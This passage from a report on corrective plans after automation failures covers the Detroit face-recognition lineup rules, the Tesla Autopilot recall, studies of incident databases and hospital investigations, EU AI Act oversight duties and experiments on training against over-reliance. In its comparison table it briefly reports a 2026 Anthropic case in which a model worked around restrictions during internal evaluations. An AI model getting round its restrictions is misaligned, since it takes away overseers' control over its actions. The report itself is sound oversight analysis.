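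The limit on lineups does more because it removes a misleading confirmation. Software that searches for faces like the thief's will return someone who looks like the thief. If police then put that person in a lineup, a witness has good reason to choose them even if they are innocent. The detective seems to have two pieces of evidence, but the witness's choice largely repeats the software's match. The ACLU of Michigan's *Facial Recognition* calls the result a "rigged lineup" and attributes every wrongful arrest involving the technology in Detroit to this procedure.

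Ranking fixes by type probably undervalues a well-designed rule like this limit. The limit counts as a weaker action because it is a new policy, and no software stops officers who ignore it. But it requires separate evidence, which is more definite than telling officers to take care. If the evidence really is separate, the limit comes close to redundancy, an intermediate action. An outsider can also check in a case file whether that evidence existed before the lineup, but not whether a detective was sceptical enough.

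The settlement also requires the examiners who run the searches to tell detectives, courts and attorneys what made a search less reliable. For a detective, this is a warning about a specific match, and its effect depends on whether the detective heeds it. Telling a defence attorney may be more valuable, because the attorney's job is to find the error, but this may happen only after the arrest, when some of the harm has been done.

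The audit does not fit any level of the hierarchy, because it looks for past mistakes and does not prevent new ones. It could still help people whom the police wrongly arrested before 2024. It covers only cases with a warrant, so it would miss a lineup that went wrong but did not lead to a warrant.

The strongest fix would have been to stop using the technology, which Michigan Public reports was what Williams wanted most. That would have eliminated this source of error, but detectives would have lost the leads the software provides when it is right, and they would still have used eyewitnesses, who also make mistakes. Short of a ban, the city could have turned the rule on lineups into an engineering control by having the software that prepares lineups block anyone found through a face recognition search until the file contained other evidence. An officer could still enter poor evidence to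 get past the block, so a supervisor or prosecutor would have to judge its quality.

Detroit's commitments are clearer than what has happened since 2024. The ACLU, which negotiated the new rules, describes them as the strongest of any US police department. That claim compares policies, and does not establish that officers follow the rules or that wrongful arrests have become rarer. The court can enforce the agreement for four years, until mid-2028. Few corrective plans have an outside body with that power, which is a considerable advantage for a fix that depends on people following a rule. After 2028, the rules will depend more on the department's willingness to keep them.

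### The Tesla Autopilot recall

The Tesla case has the most public evidence about whether a fix worked. Autopilot combines Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane, with cruise control that keeps a distance from the car in front. The driver has to supervise it constantly. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, spent more than two years investigating crashes in which Autopilot was in use.

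NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) gives the findings. Investigators examined 956 crashes and set aside 489, for instance because the data were too thin or another vehicle was at fault. They sorted the remaining 467 into three groups:

- In 211, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid, or at least to hit less hard.
- In 145, the car left the road where its tyres had little grip, for example in the wet.
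- In 111, the car left the road after the driver had switched off Autosteer by accident, by moving the wheel.

At least 13 of the crashes were fatal, and NHTSA concluded that foreseeable misuse by drivers had played an apparent role in them. Calling the misuse foreseeable shifts much of the blame from the driver to the design. The agency argued that Autopilot gave drivers confidence because it did so much of the driving and was so easy to switch on, while its controls did too little to keep them attentive. Tesla wrote in its filing that the controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". According to Electrek (2024), the company did not agree that poor driver monitoring had led to the crashes, but it agreed to add more warnings.

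Tesla recalled about two million cars on December 12, 2023, and sent the fix as a software update. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists the fix's five parts, which are graded in the table.

| Problem | Change | Grade on the action hierarchy |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers are confused about which functions are on | An optional setting starts Autopilot with one pull of the stalk; moving the wheel then switches off both functions, and the car slows more noticeably | Intermediate (software modification), if the driver turns it on |
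| Drivers can use Autopilot off the highway | Stricter demands for attention near traffic controls, such as lights | Weaker, or intermediate as a targeted alert |
| Drivers stop attending just after switching on | More monitoring in the first moments | Weaker, or intermediate as a targeted alert |
| Drivers stop attending later | A one-week suspension of Autopilot after three or five forced shutdowns | Intermediate; it blocks use, but only after repeated lapses |
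| Alerts are small and easy to miss | Larger text, higher on the screen, in two models | Weaker (warning) |

Most of the recall works only if a driver notices a prompt and responds, so the whole recall can't be classified as an engineering control, even though all five fixes were changes to software.

The change to the alerts is the clearest example. Bigger, better-placed text helps a driver who has not seen the message, but does less for one who is thinking about something else. In the experiments described earlier, moving a display to the centre of the screen did not help people catch automation failures.

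The suspension is more of a restriction, because a driver cannot ignore it. But it doesn't protect anyone during the lapses that lead up to it, and it works partly as a threat, which is effective only if the driver has it in mind.

Tesla's fix for the use of Autopilot off the highway did not match the problem, which is that drivers can turn the system on where it does not belong. A stronger fix would have used the car's location to block Autopilot on unsuitable roads. Tesla instead required more attention from drivers at certain points on those roads. Blocking Autopilot would have annoyed owners who like using it in town, and maps of suitable roads contain mistakes. But it would have protected drivers who were not paying attention, and inattention was evident in many of the crashes.

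None of the five changes deals directly with slippery roads, although crashes on them made up almost a third of the 467. Tesla released one update to reduce crashes caused by hydroplaning, when a tyre slides on a layer of water, and another to reduce high-speed collisions in lanes that force a turn. Neither was part of the recall, and NHTSA asked the company why. If these updates changed how the car itself drove, they may have been stronger than anything in the official remedy.

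In April 2024, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall was adequate (*Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness*, 2024). By then it knew of 20 crashes in cars that already had the update. Nine were frontal collisions, six involved slippery roads, and five happened after Autosteer was accidentally switched off, so all three original groups of crashes were still occurring.

The update may have reduced the risk of crashes even though twenty occurred in a little over four months. With around two million cars on the road, some crashes would continue even if the fix had halved the risk. A better test would compare crashes per mile driven with Autopilot before and after the update, and NHTSA asked Tesla for the mileage needed to do this.

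In the agency's own tests, engineers covered the camera that watches the driver and could not identify any difference between updated and older cars in when the warnings began. This result was preliminary and covered only one condition, but it matters because a driver who wants to avoid monitoring can cover the camera. The engineers also found that a driver could change the new one-pull setting while the car was moving. On cars already on the road, the setting was off until the owner turned it on in a menu. This intermediate action therefore depends on the driver's initiative, and the least attentive drivers seem unlikely to look for the setting. Tesla had also altered the sensitivity of the extra monitoring after release. The effect of that change isn't clear, but it shows that a company can use software to weaken a fix it delivered the same way, without the owner doing anything.

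Phil Koopman, who studies automated driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2024) that Tesla had tried "to do the least possible remedy". The test results only partly support this critic's view of the company's motives, because they suggest that the remedy was weak in places but not why it was weak.

Tesla had installed the update in 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 recalled cars (nearly 99%) by January 2026, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). That is an excellent completion rate, but it doesn't measure whether drivers pay more attention. A company that reported only this figure could make a doubtful remedy look like a success.

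The inquiry appears to be unfinished. More than two and a half years after opening it, NHTSA does not seem to have announced that it has closed the inquiry or reached a conclusion. CBT News still described Autopilot as under investigation in an undated report on a later investigation of Tesla's more capable Full Self-Driving software, but that is only indirect evidence of the inquiry's current status.

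Tesla has withdrawn Autopilot from new cars in the United States, for a different reason. In December 2025 a California judge ruled that the name "Autopilot" was misleading. Electrek (2026) reports that Tesla stopped using the name in its marketing and ended Autopilot in January 2026. Tesla also added a note to the name of Full Self-Driving saying that the driver must supervise it. The note is a label, which is a weaker action, while ending Autopilot looks at first like elimination.

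The withdrawal does not affect the recalled cars. Auto Connected Car's *RIP Telsa AutoPilot* (2026) reports that existing owners keep the software and that new cars in Europe still come with a basic version. Some American buyers who would have used Autopilot may choose Full Self-Driving instead, which also needs a driver to supervise it. The later investigation, which covers about 2.9 million vehicles, gives some reason for caution about that replacement. In at least six cases, a car using Full Self-Driving ran a red light and hit another vehicle.

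### The four cases compared

In the table, a "stronger fix" is one that would have depended less on the overseer. Each stronger fix also has drawbacks, so the organisation was not necessarily wrong to choose another.

| Case | Who or what was at fault | Announced fixes and their grades | Stronger fix available | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, 2025 | A user and a misconfigured role, according to Amazon; the AI agent, according to the Financial Times | Peer review (weaker, or intermediate if independent); staff training (weaker) | Narrower permissions for agents; limits on how far a change can spread | No public measure; dispute over later outages |
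| Anthropic, 2026 | Mainly the model, which worked around restrictions | No live internet access in internal evaluations (stronger) | Similar limits on internal use | Prevents the harm in evaluations while it lasts; internal use is outside it |
| Detroit, settled 2024 | The detective, and a city without a policy or training | Training (weaker); limit on lineups (weaker by type, close to intermediate); disclosure of a search's weaknesses (weaker to intermediate) | Ending use of face recognition | Court can enforce the terms until 2028; effect on arrests not established |
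| Tesla, 2023 | Drivers' misuse, which the regulator called foreseeable | Alerts and monitoring (weaker to intermediate); suspensions and an optional setting (intermediate) | Blocking Autopilot on unsuitable roads | Update in nearly 99% of cars; 20 later crashes known by April 2024; inquiry apparently still open |

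## How often training is the chosen fix, and why

Amazon and Detroit both used staff training, among other fixes, after their failures. Training made up 61% of the recommendations in one study of hospital investigations, but only about one in seven published responses to AI incidents included training or something like it. The hospital researchers read internal investigation reports, while the AI researchers had to rely on news articles, so this gap is poor evidence that AI organisations choose better fixes than hospitals do.

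### Counts from AI incidents

The largest count is in *When AI Fails, What's Next?* by Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026). It covers 9,705 entries from three public collections of AI incidents, with one news article per entry. A language model listed the actions that each article reported after the incident, and found none in 2,803 articles. It then sorted the actions in the rest into 32 types, with up to five types per entry, which left 6,893 classified records. Training falls under the type "training and supportive measures".

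| Database | Classified records | With "training and supportive measures" |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | 1,127 | 186 (16.5%) |
| AIAAIC Repository | 1,218 | 131 (10.8%) |
| OECD AI Incidents Monitor | 4,548 | 655 (14.4%) |

Restrictions on a system or its use, such as switching off a feature or pausing a service in one country, appeared in 19.5% to 25.2% of records, depending on the database. They were more common than training in all three databases. Legal and regulatory actions were even more common, at 33.5% to 44.6%.

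The training figures probably overstate how often organisations trained anyone, because the category also covers hiring, counselling for victims and media literacy programmes. One example counted as training is the chatbot company Character.AI, which said after a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide that it had hired a head of trust and safety and other safety staff. The figures for restrictions are also imprecise. They include OpenAI's decision to change how ChatGPT answers personal questions and to remind users to take breaks, although reminders are a weaker action on the action hierarchy.

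The language model had only the category names, not their definitions. Two people who labelled 300 records under the same conditions agreed with the model at least as well as they agreed with each other. This suggests that the model applied the names sensibly, but it doesn't establish that its labels match what the researchers meant by the categories.

Relying on news coverage is a bigger problem. Popchanovska and colleagues point out that companies seldom publish internal engineering work, such as model retraining, so the data probably understate changes to systems. Journalists are also unlikely to hear about a training session for caseworkers. For the AI Incident Database, the researchers used the first report linked to each incident, which may have appeared before the organisation settled on a lasting fix. Some of the labelled fixes are also promises that nobody has checked.

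These data therefore do not show that organisations default to training after AI failures, though they don't rule it out, at least for failures that an overseer should have caught. Many AI incidents have no overseer. When a criminal clones someone's voice to defraud their parents, for example, nobody is responsible for checking the output.

*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) estimates how many AI incidents involve people trusting AI too much. Three language models read the titles and descriptions of 1,339 incidents in the AI Incident Database, and all three labelled 147 of them, or 11%, as over-reliance. One of the researchers then coded 100 incidents by hand without seeing the models' labels. The researcher disagreed with about three in ten of the over-reliance labels and found about as many cases that the models had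 missed. The 11% is therefore rough, and a short description may not mention whether anyone checked the output.

A count of the fixes that followed those 147 incidents would be much better evidence of whether training is the default. Neither team made one, and the public record may be too thin for it. In 2023, the editors of the AI Incident Database began tagging official responses, meaning public statements by an organisation allegedly responsible for developing or deploying the system. By March 2025 they had tagged responses for 48 of 962 incidents, according to *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025).

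Even that small number is too high, because Richards and colleagues read the tagged reports and found that 97% did not meet the database's own definition. Most of these recorded the reactions of victims, lawmakers and others, or comments that a company had made to a journalist. Only five were official responses. (The paper gives the total as both 163 and 64 reports, but only 163 is consistent with 97%.) In the official responses, organisations said they intended to learn but did not specify what they would do differently. Outsiders will therefore usually have no corrective plan to assess.

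Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, found that regulators and researchers have not agreed on what counts as an AI incident or what a report should contain. A reporting framework from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, lists over-reliance and human error among the possible causes of an incident. If organisations used those categories consistently and reported their fixes, researchers could compare which fixes follow each cause. However, an investigator who can tick "human error" may feel less need to ask why the person made the error.

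### Counts from hospitals

Researchers have graded thousands of hospital investigators' recommendations on the action hierarchy. Kwok, Mah and Pang (2020), in *Our first review*, read all 214 reports on serious events at Hong Kong's 43 public hospitals and institutes over two years. They graded 18 of the 760 recommendations as strong, 116 as medium and 626 as weak. Training and education, including counselling, accounted for 466.

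The published percentages, 82% weak and 61% training, are shares of the 760 recommendations, not of the 214 reports. The paper does not state how many reports recommended training, so it would be wrong to say that 61% of investigations did. The totals agree, although the rounded shares for the three grades add up to 99%.

The weak group includes 104 recommendations to study a problem further, and some of those studies may have led to stronger fixes. Without them, the weak share falls only slightly, to 80%, but the training share rises to 71%.

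The investigators recommended training more than five times as often as they found a problem with it. Of the 504 root causes they identified, only 87 concerned education and training. The most common root cause, with 152 cases, was staff not following a policy or guideline. Kwok and colleagues noticed that this was labelled a "violation" in many reports even when the person had forgotten a step. These staff often already knew the rule that a course would teach.

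An AI overseer's lapse could easily end up in the same category. If a caseworker approves a letter without reading it, an investigator may record a breach of the checking policy and recommend a refresher course on the policy. It would be more useful to find that the caseworker had seen 199 correct letters in a row. Only six recommendations in the Hong Kong reports were for the more demanding kind of training, simulation with refresher sessions.

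Hong Kong is an extreme case. *Exploring the "Black Box" of Recommendation Generation* (Lea, Lawton and colleagues, 2023) combined 4,579 recommendations from ten studies in six countries. Training was again the most common type, but made up only 27%. Of the 3,262 recommendations the reviewers could place on the action hierarchy, 6.8% were strong and 65% were weak.

The review is not independent confirmation, because it includes the Hong Kong recommendations. If the reviewers kept the original coding, more than a third of all the training recommendations came from Hong Kong, and training made up about 21% of the recommendations from elsewhere. The reviewers also found 656 recommendations too vague to classify, such as "Medication incident action plan implemented", which doesn't show whether the hospital had changed anything.

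A newer study weakens the claim that hospitals usually choose training. *Do patient safety incident investigations align with systems thinking?* (Bowditch, Molloy and colleagues, 2025) examined 300 investigations of the most serious incidents in three Australian states in 2022 and 2023. Some recommendations combined several actions, so the researchers made 1,314 classifications from 1,006 recommendations. They rated 6% as strong, 51% as medium and 43% as weak. Training accounted for 16%, slightly less than reviews of existing policies.

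Australian hospitals may have improved, or they may investigate the worst incidents more thoroughly, but some of the difference probably comes from the coding. Bowditch and colleagues gave "sharing learning" its own category, whereas the Hong Kong researchers had no such category and probably counted much of it as training. The size of the medium group also depends on rating policy reviews as medium, which is generous because the action hierarchy rates a new policy as a weaker action. If reviews of old policies counted as weaker too, the share of weaker actions would rise from 43% to 62%.

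| Source | What the researchers counted | Training | Strong actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popchanovska and colleagues | 6,893 records of responses to AI incidents | 11–17%, including hiring and victim support | Not graded |
| Kwok and colleagues | 760 hospital recommendations | 61% | 2% |
| Lea and colleagues | 4,579 hospital recommendations, 3,262 of them graded | 27% of all; 39% of those graded | 7% of those graded |
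| Bowditch and colleagues | 1,314 classifications of hospital recommendations | 16% | 6% |

The hospital studies differ on how often training is recommended, but in each of them strong actions are rare. A hospital that stops recommending training may rewrite policies instead, which also leaves the burden on staff.

### How far the hospital figures apply to AI

The hospital percentages are poor estimates for AI. A developer such as Anthropic controls its own software and can change it quickly, while a hospital buys most of its equipment. Many hospital incidents, such as surgical instruments left inside patients, also have little to do with software, and the Hong Kong reports included only 15 recommendations to modify software. A company facing bad publicity has a reason to switch off a feature visibly, whereas a hospital panel writes mainly for its own managers.

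The process that leads investigators to choose training is more likely to apply to AI failures, especially those at deployers, the organisations that use an AI system in their work. Like hospitals, deployers often depend on technology that someone else designed, and they investigate failures with their own staff.

One group of incidents in Hong Kong resembled an AI failure. Doctors prescribed drugs that patients were known to be allergic to, because staff had typed the allergies into a free-text box that the medication software could not check against prescriptions. Some panels recommended training staff or reminding them to check allergy histories. Others recommended converting the free text into structured entries so that the software could raise an alert. The weakness was the same in each case, so it did not determine which fix the panels chose.

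None of these counts measures whether the fixes worked. Lea and colleagues found that no study in their review reported comprehensively on whether incidents happened again. The grades are only predictions, so a low share of strong actions is a reason to examine a plan more closely, but it does not prove that patients or claimants remain at risk.

### Why investigators choose training

Training is quick and cheap to arrange. Hong Kong panels had eight weeks to submit their reports, and a hospital could hold a training session in that time. To fix a flaw in the electronic record system that all the public hospitals shared, a panel had to consult staff, get approval from several committees and wait for technicians to test the change. Kwok and colleagues report that this usually took months, if not years.

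AI investigators may face even shorter deadlines. Sidhu and colleagues explain that the EU AI Act requires organisations to notify the authorities of a serious incident within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm. The deadline applies to the report, not the fix, but an organisation may want to show there that it has already acted.

Training is attractive because it is quick and lets the AI system keep running as before. A benefits office can revoke its AI system's permission to send letters in minutes, which is faster than organising a course, but the office then loses the time the system was saving. A manager who compares the two fixes should consider the harm from further errors as well as the lost time.

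Investigators also tend to recommend changes they have the authority to make. Kwok and colleagues suggest that panels often saw their investigation as limited to one department, where extra training and reminders were among the few options. In the benefits office, a team leader can book a course for caseworkers but probably cannot tell the IT department to hold letters until the wage records arrive. Bowditch and colleagues cite research in which investigators doubted that anyone would carry out their recommendations, a doubt that may keep some from asking for a software change at all.

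A single incident can also seem too little to justify an expensive change. According to Kwok and colleagues, staff may object when a panel wants to change a whole system because of what they see as one colleague's mistake. The researchers recommend analysing similar incidents together. Ten missed errors of the same kind are harder to blame on one careless person, and they give the IT department a better reason to act.

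Lack of expertise is another likely cause. Hong Kong's hospital authority had last run a central course on investigation in 2009, and most panel members had no formal training in it. Kwok and colleagues therefore want panels to include specialists in human factors, the study of how people work with equipment and procedures. They also recommend training for investigators, which is slightly awkward, but it would teach them something they did not know and would accompany changes to the panels and the report template.

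Almost every Australian report stated that the investigators had used an approach based on systems thinking, which looks for causes in the whole organisation. Yet 47% of the contributing-factor classifications concerned people, such as staff decisions and team communication, and 32 of the 300 investigations identified only such factors. Investigators who look mainly at staff actions are likely to recommend changes to how staff work.

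Deployers also usually can't alter a supplier's model, so each side can hold the other responsible for its errors. Richards and colleagues describe a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, that made far more errors in a hospital than its developer had advertised. A spokesperson for the developer said that customers had been able to tailor the tool. If each side expects the other to fix the software, training the nurses may be the only action that nobody disputes.

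A deployer that can't retrain a model can still change the system around it. It can use the model for fewer kinds of cases, remove permissions or stop using the product. The supplier's control over the model therefore explains why a deployer's plan leaves out model retraining, but not why the plan includes nothing stronger than a training course for overseers.

When users don't control the model, little may change after it fails, as in cases of invented legal citations. Popchanovska and colleagues traced five records of incidents in which American lawyers filed documents citing court cases that ChatGPT or another AI tool had made up. The records contain no mention of a restriction on the tools or a lasting change at a law firm. Courts imposed fines and other payments, one lawyer promised to verify ChatGPT's output in future, and a firm in Utah dismissed the law clerk who had prepared its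 filing. Although the firms could not stop ChatGPT from inventing cases, they could have blocked any filing until software had found each citation in a legal database.

### Blame and the moral crumple zone

Organisations also choose training because they hold the operator responsible for the failure. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had limited control over it. The front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside, but Elish argues that a moral crumple zone protects the technology and its makers at the expense of the nearest human operator.

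One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected, so the pilots suddenly had to take over in conditions the automation could not handle. They became confused and lost control. They made serious errors, but she argues that accounts centred on those errors neglected how automation had shaped the situation, partly by leaving pilots with less practice at flying by hand.

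People who oversee AI systems are in a similar position. A benefits office may describe its caseworkers as the safeguard that makes an AI system acceptable, so when a wrong demand goes out, the caseworker who approved it is the obvious person to blame. Training then seems like the natural remedy, and can even seem kind, because the alternative might be discipline. But with either response, the office assumes that the caseworker was the part of the system that failed.

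The news site CNET told readers that a human editor had checked the facts in its AI-written articles before publication, according to records that Popchanovska and colleagues examined. CNET eventually corrected more than half of those articles. If the editors had checked everything, the mistakes would seem to be theirs. Even so, CNET's parent company temporarily paused the AI-generated articles.

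Richards and colleagues found that companies' indirect statements, such as comments to journalists, often blamed a third party or the user. Amazon likewise blamed "user error", although it also blamed a misconfigured role. The researchers read only a small set of responses, so their finding cannot show how common blame-shifting is. These statements also don't prove that blame led to a particular fix.

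The idea of a moral crumple zone can also be taken too far, because overseers are sometimes at fault. In one New York case, lawyers cited six court decisions that did not exist. They had a professional duty to read what they cited, and could have checked six decisions quickly. A fair investigator would ask whether the overseer had the time, information and authority to catch the error, as these lawyers did. A caseworker who has to approve 40 letters a day without access to current wage records lacks the time and information, and a training course would not provide them.

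### What the EU AI Act requires

The law can also make training attractive, because a company may have to provide it anyway. The most relevant provisions of the EU AI Act are Article 4, on AI literacy (the knowledge people need to use AI sensibly), and Article 14, on human oversight. In 2026 the EU reworded Article 4 and postponed Article 14 through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. The amendments entered into force on July 27, according to the law firm Cooley.

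| Provision | Who must act | Current requirement | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 4, AI literacy | Providers (developers) and deployers | Take measures to support AI literacy among staff and others acting on their behalf | In application since February 2, 2025; new wording since July 27, 2026 |
| Article 14, human oversight | Providers of high-risk systems | Design systems so that people can oversee them effectively | December 2, 2027, for listed uses such as hiring and public benefits; August 2, 2028, for AI in products covered by EU safety law |

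The original Article 4 required organisations to do their best to ensure "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff. AI Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026) explains that under the weaker new version, organisations must still take measures to support literacy but do not have to guarantee that each person reaches a certain level. AI Campus, a German learning platform, welcomed the decision to keep the duty, though it provides AI courses and so may benefit from it.

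The duty now concerns what the organisation provides more than what its staff can do. It is reasonable not to demand a guarantee, since no employer can promise what every employee will learn. But a company that runs a course after a failure can add it to its compliance records whether or not its overseers catch more errors afterwards. It should not also present the course as evidence that it has fixed the failure.

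Article 14 starts with system design. Providers must build oversight measures into a high-risk system where technically feasible, or identify measures for the deployer to put in place. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. A working stop control is closer to an engineering control than to training, although someone still has to decide to use it.

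Other parts of the provision depend more on the overseer. The system must enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, and the cheapest way to meet that requirement may be a warning or a lesson. The former Tesla president's experience suggests that this may not be enough. Article 26 requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them, so training alone does not meet the legal standard.

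Article 14 also has a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely, for instance by their faces. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. This is closer to redundancy than to a double check. The rule has exceptions, such as police use where EU or national law considers the requirement disproportionate, so it might not cover a case like Robert Williams's.

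*EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that the postponement left Article 14's human oversight obligations for the listed high-risk uses unchanged. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) also describes a delay to 2027 and 2028. For at least another year, the Act will require organisations to support their staff's knowledge of AI, but its requirement to design high-risk systems for effective oversight will not yet apply. An organisation that follows only the current legal deadlines will therefore start with the weaker kind of measure.

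Critics disagree about what is wrong with the high-risk rules. The legal scholar Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks they are too demanding and that the amendments mainly bought the EU time without solving this. Another criticism is that rules on human oversight require people to do something they can't.

### Ben Green's critique and the case for oversight rules

Ben Green made that second criticism in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He surveyed 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. Some prohibit fully automated decisions, some emphasise that staff may overrule the algorithm, and others require "meaningful" human involvement.

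Green first argues that people cannot reliably do what these policies require. They struggle to judge an algorithm's output, often defer to it when it is wrong, and sometimes overrule it when it is right. He then argues that if oversight does not work, a rule requiring it gives false reassurance, which makes it easier for an agency to adopt a faulty algorithm. When the algorithm causes harm, the agency and its supplier can blame the person who was supposed to be in control, so the law would have helped create what Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

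The evidence for the first argument is fairly strong where people monitor a system that is usually right. The British mammography readers missed more cancers with AI, but they did not become worse at rejecting false alarms. Oversight may therefore work for some kinds of error and fail for others, and a general rule requiring "human oversight" does not distinguish between them.

The second argument, that oversight rules lead agencies to adopt bad algorithms, is harder to test because researchers would need to know what those agencies would have done without the rules. Some might have rejected the algorithm, but others might have used it with nobody checking it. Having no check would be worse for a claimant who receives a wrong demand and needs someone with the power to cancel it.

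Keeping a person involved has other benefits. An overseer may notice an unusual case that the developers never tested, such as a claimant whose employer has reported someone else's wages. People affected by a decision may also want to explain their circumstances to someone who can respond. An overseer can provide these benefits without catching every error, but needs time and real authority to do so. Many corrective plans offer overseers only more training.

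Green would keep human oversight but move the main responsibility from the individual overseer to the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using it and provide evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review that justification, and the agency would need democratic approval to go ahead.

Doing this for every minor tool would be slow and expensive, and Green wrote about governments, not private companies. But requiring evidence suits corrective plans, and it is compatible with Article 14, which already requires that people can oversee a system "effectively". If the benefits office wanted to keep its letter-writing system and rely on trained caseworkers, it would first have to show that they catch wrong demands at their normal pace of work. If they could not, the office would have to change the system or stop using it for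 those letters.

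## Whether instruction and AI literacy courses reduce over-reliance

A benefits office whose corrective plan was a course would struggle to meet Green's requirement, because it would need to know how many wrong letters its caseworkers would have caught without the course. AI literacy courses usually cover how a system works, where it tends to fail and how to judge its output. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded from studies of older automation that training does not prevent automation bias. Researchers have since tested short texts, warnings, a workshop and a 20-hour course with people using chatbots or simulated AI advice, but only some of their studies can show whether the teaching helped.

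### The comparison that answers the question

A study of whether a course reduces over-reliance must compare people who took it with similar people who did not, and show both groups a mix of right and wrong AI output. The untrained group shows how often people accept wrong output without the course. Random assignment is the best way to make the groups similar, because people who volunteer for a course may already be more careful.

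How people respond to correct output matters because a course can reduce over-reliance by making them reject more of everything. Suppose untrained caseworkers approve 60% of wrong letters and 95% of correct ones. The table shows two ways a course could lower the approval rate for wrong letters to 40%.

| Caseworkers | Wrong letters approved | Correct letters approved | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 60% | 95% | 1.39 |
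| Trained, and more discerning | 40% | 95% | 1.90 |
| Trained, and more suspicious | 40% | 75% | 0.93 |

The last column shows d′, a measure from signal detection theory of how well people tell two things apart, regardless of how inclined they are to say yes. It is calculated as d′ = z(H) − z(F), where H is the share of correct letters approved, F is the share of wrong letters approved, and z converts each share into a position on the normal curve. A caseworker who approved wrong and correct letters equally often would score zero. The suspicious caseworkers catch as many wrong letters as the discerning ones, but they are worse than untrained caseworkers at telling wrong letters from correct ones. Both courses would therefore look successful in a study that measured only the number of wrong letters caught.

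### Short texts and warnings

In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) randomly assigned Estonian students in their final year of school to read either a general introduction to ChatGPT or a longer text that also explained how it works, its limits and how to use it wisely, with screenshots of its mistakes. Students spent an average of 4.3 minutes reading the longer text and 0.9 minutes reading the general introduction. Each student then saw eight mathematics puzzles with answers ChatGPT had actually given, four right and four wrong, and decided whether to use each answer.

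Students accepted 52.1% of the wrong answers overall. The 19 trained students accepted 48.7% and the 17 untrained students 55.9%, a difference that could be due to chance. But the trained students also ignored 36.8% of the correct answers, compared with 19.1% for the untrained students, a statistically significant difference. Across all eight answers, the untrained students made the right choice about 5.0 times on average and the trained students about 4.6 times.

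The result for wrong answers is very uncertain because the study had only 36 students. The published averages imply a 95% confidence interval from about 27 percentage points fewer wrong answers accepted to about 13 points more, so the text could have helped quite a lot or done some harm. Puppart and Aru suggest that a larger study would probably not find a large effect, which is a reasonable guess but goes further than their data. They also left out five students who had read the training text in under 30 seconds. This probably makes the training look more effective than it would be in an employer's course, which also has to work for people who skim it.

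The two results look like mild general suspicion. Puppart and Aru doubt this, because students who had grown wary of ChatGPT should also have accepted fewer of its wrong answers. The students did accept slightly fewer, but the study was too small to show whether the change was real.

The trained students did not take longer over their decisions, although students who took longer tended to accept fewer wrong answers. The trained students also reported no clear gain in their knowledge of ChatGPT's limits, perhaps because they already knew about them. If so, the text only reminded them of those limits and did not change how they worked, much as the Hong Kong hospital staff broke rules they had already learned.

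Students who rejected a wrong answer also had to choose the right one from four other options. They did so in 22 of 69 cases (32%), not much better than the 25% expected from guessing. This report's catch rate requires overseers to correct an error as well as detect it, and students cannot learn to solve the puzzle from a text about ChatGPT.

Suspicion would do much more harm at work, where most output is correct. If caseworkers behaved like these students and one letter in 200 was wrong, then for every 2,800 letters, the training would lead them to catch about one more wrong letter and reject nearly 500 more correct ones. An office is unlikely to see these exact figures, since people behave differently when half the answers are wrong, but a small rise in needless rejections can easily outweigh a similar improvement in the catch rate.

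Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, tested the even simpler approach of urging people to be sceptical. Their 131 participants either sorted geometric shapes by type or judged whether photographs were real or AI-generated, first alone and later with advice from a simulated AI. The advice was right about 90% of the time at first, became steadily worse until it was right less than half the time, and then recovered. One group read that the AI was very good but could make some errors. The other group also read instructions to stay cautious, trust their intuition about possible errors and decide for themselves when to rely on the advice.

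The urging made almost no difference. Participants who had read it followed 44.2% of the wrong advice, while the others followed 46.0%. These figures include cases where participants would have made the same mistake unaided. The sceptical group also gained slightly less from correct advice. The researchers ran four versions of the experiment, using two kinds of image in a laboratory and online, and only one version showed the benefit they had expected. Both groups knew that the AI could err, so the study tests the effect of adding urging to that knowledge. This is close to the situation where a manager reminds experienced caseworkers to be careful.

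A warning worked better in one experiment, reported in *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026). University students acted as clinicians and classified tissue samples by whether dark or light cells were more common. A simulated AI recommended an answer for each of 60 samples and was wrong on 10 of them, always those with the same mixture of cells. Before starting, some students read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, some read that 80% were correct, and some read nothing about its accuracy.

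When the AI was wrong, students who had read the warning about the 20% made errors 13% of the time, compared with 20% for those who had read about the 80% and 29% for those given no information. The three groups did about equally well when the AI was right, so the warning doesn't seem to have made students reject good advice. The difference between the warned and uninformed students was statistically clear only in the later half of the AI's errors. The uninformed students followed the AI more as the task went on, while the warned students followed it about as often as before.

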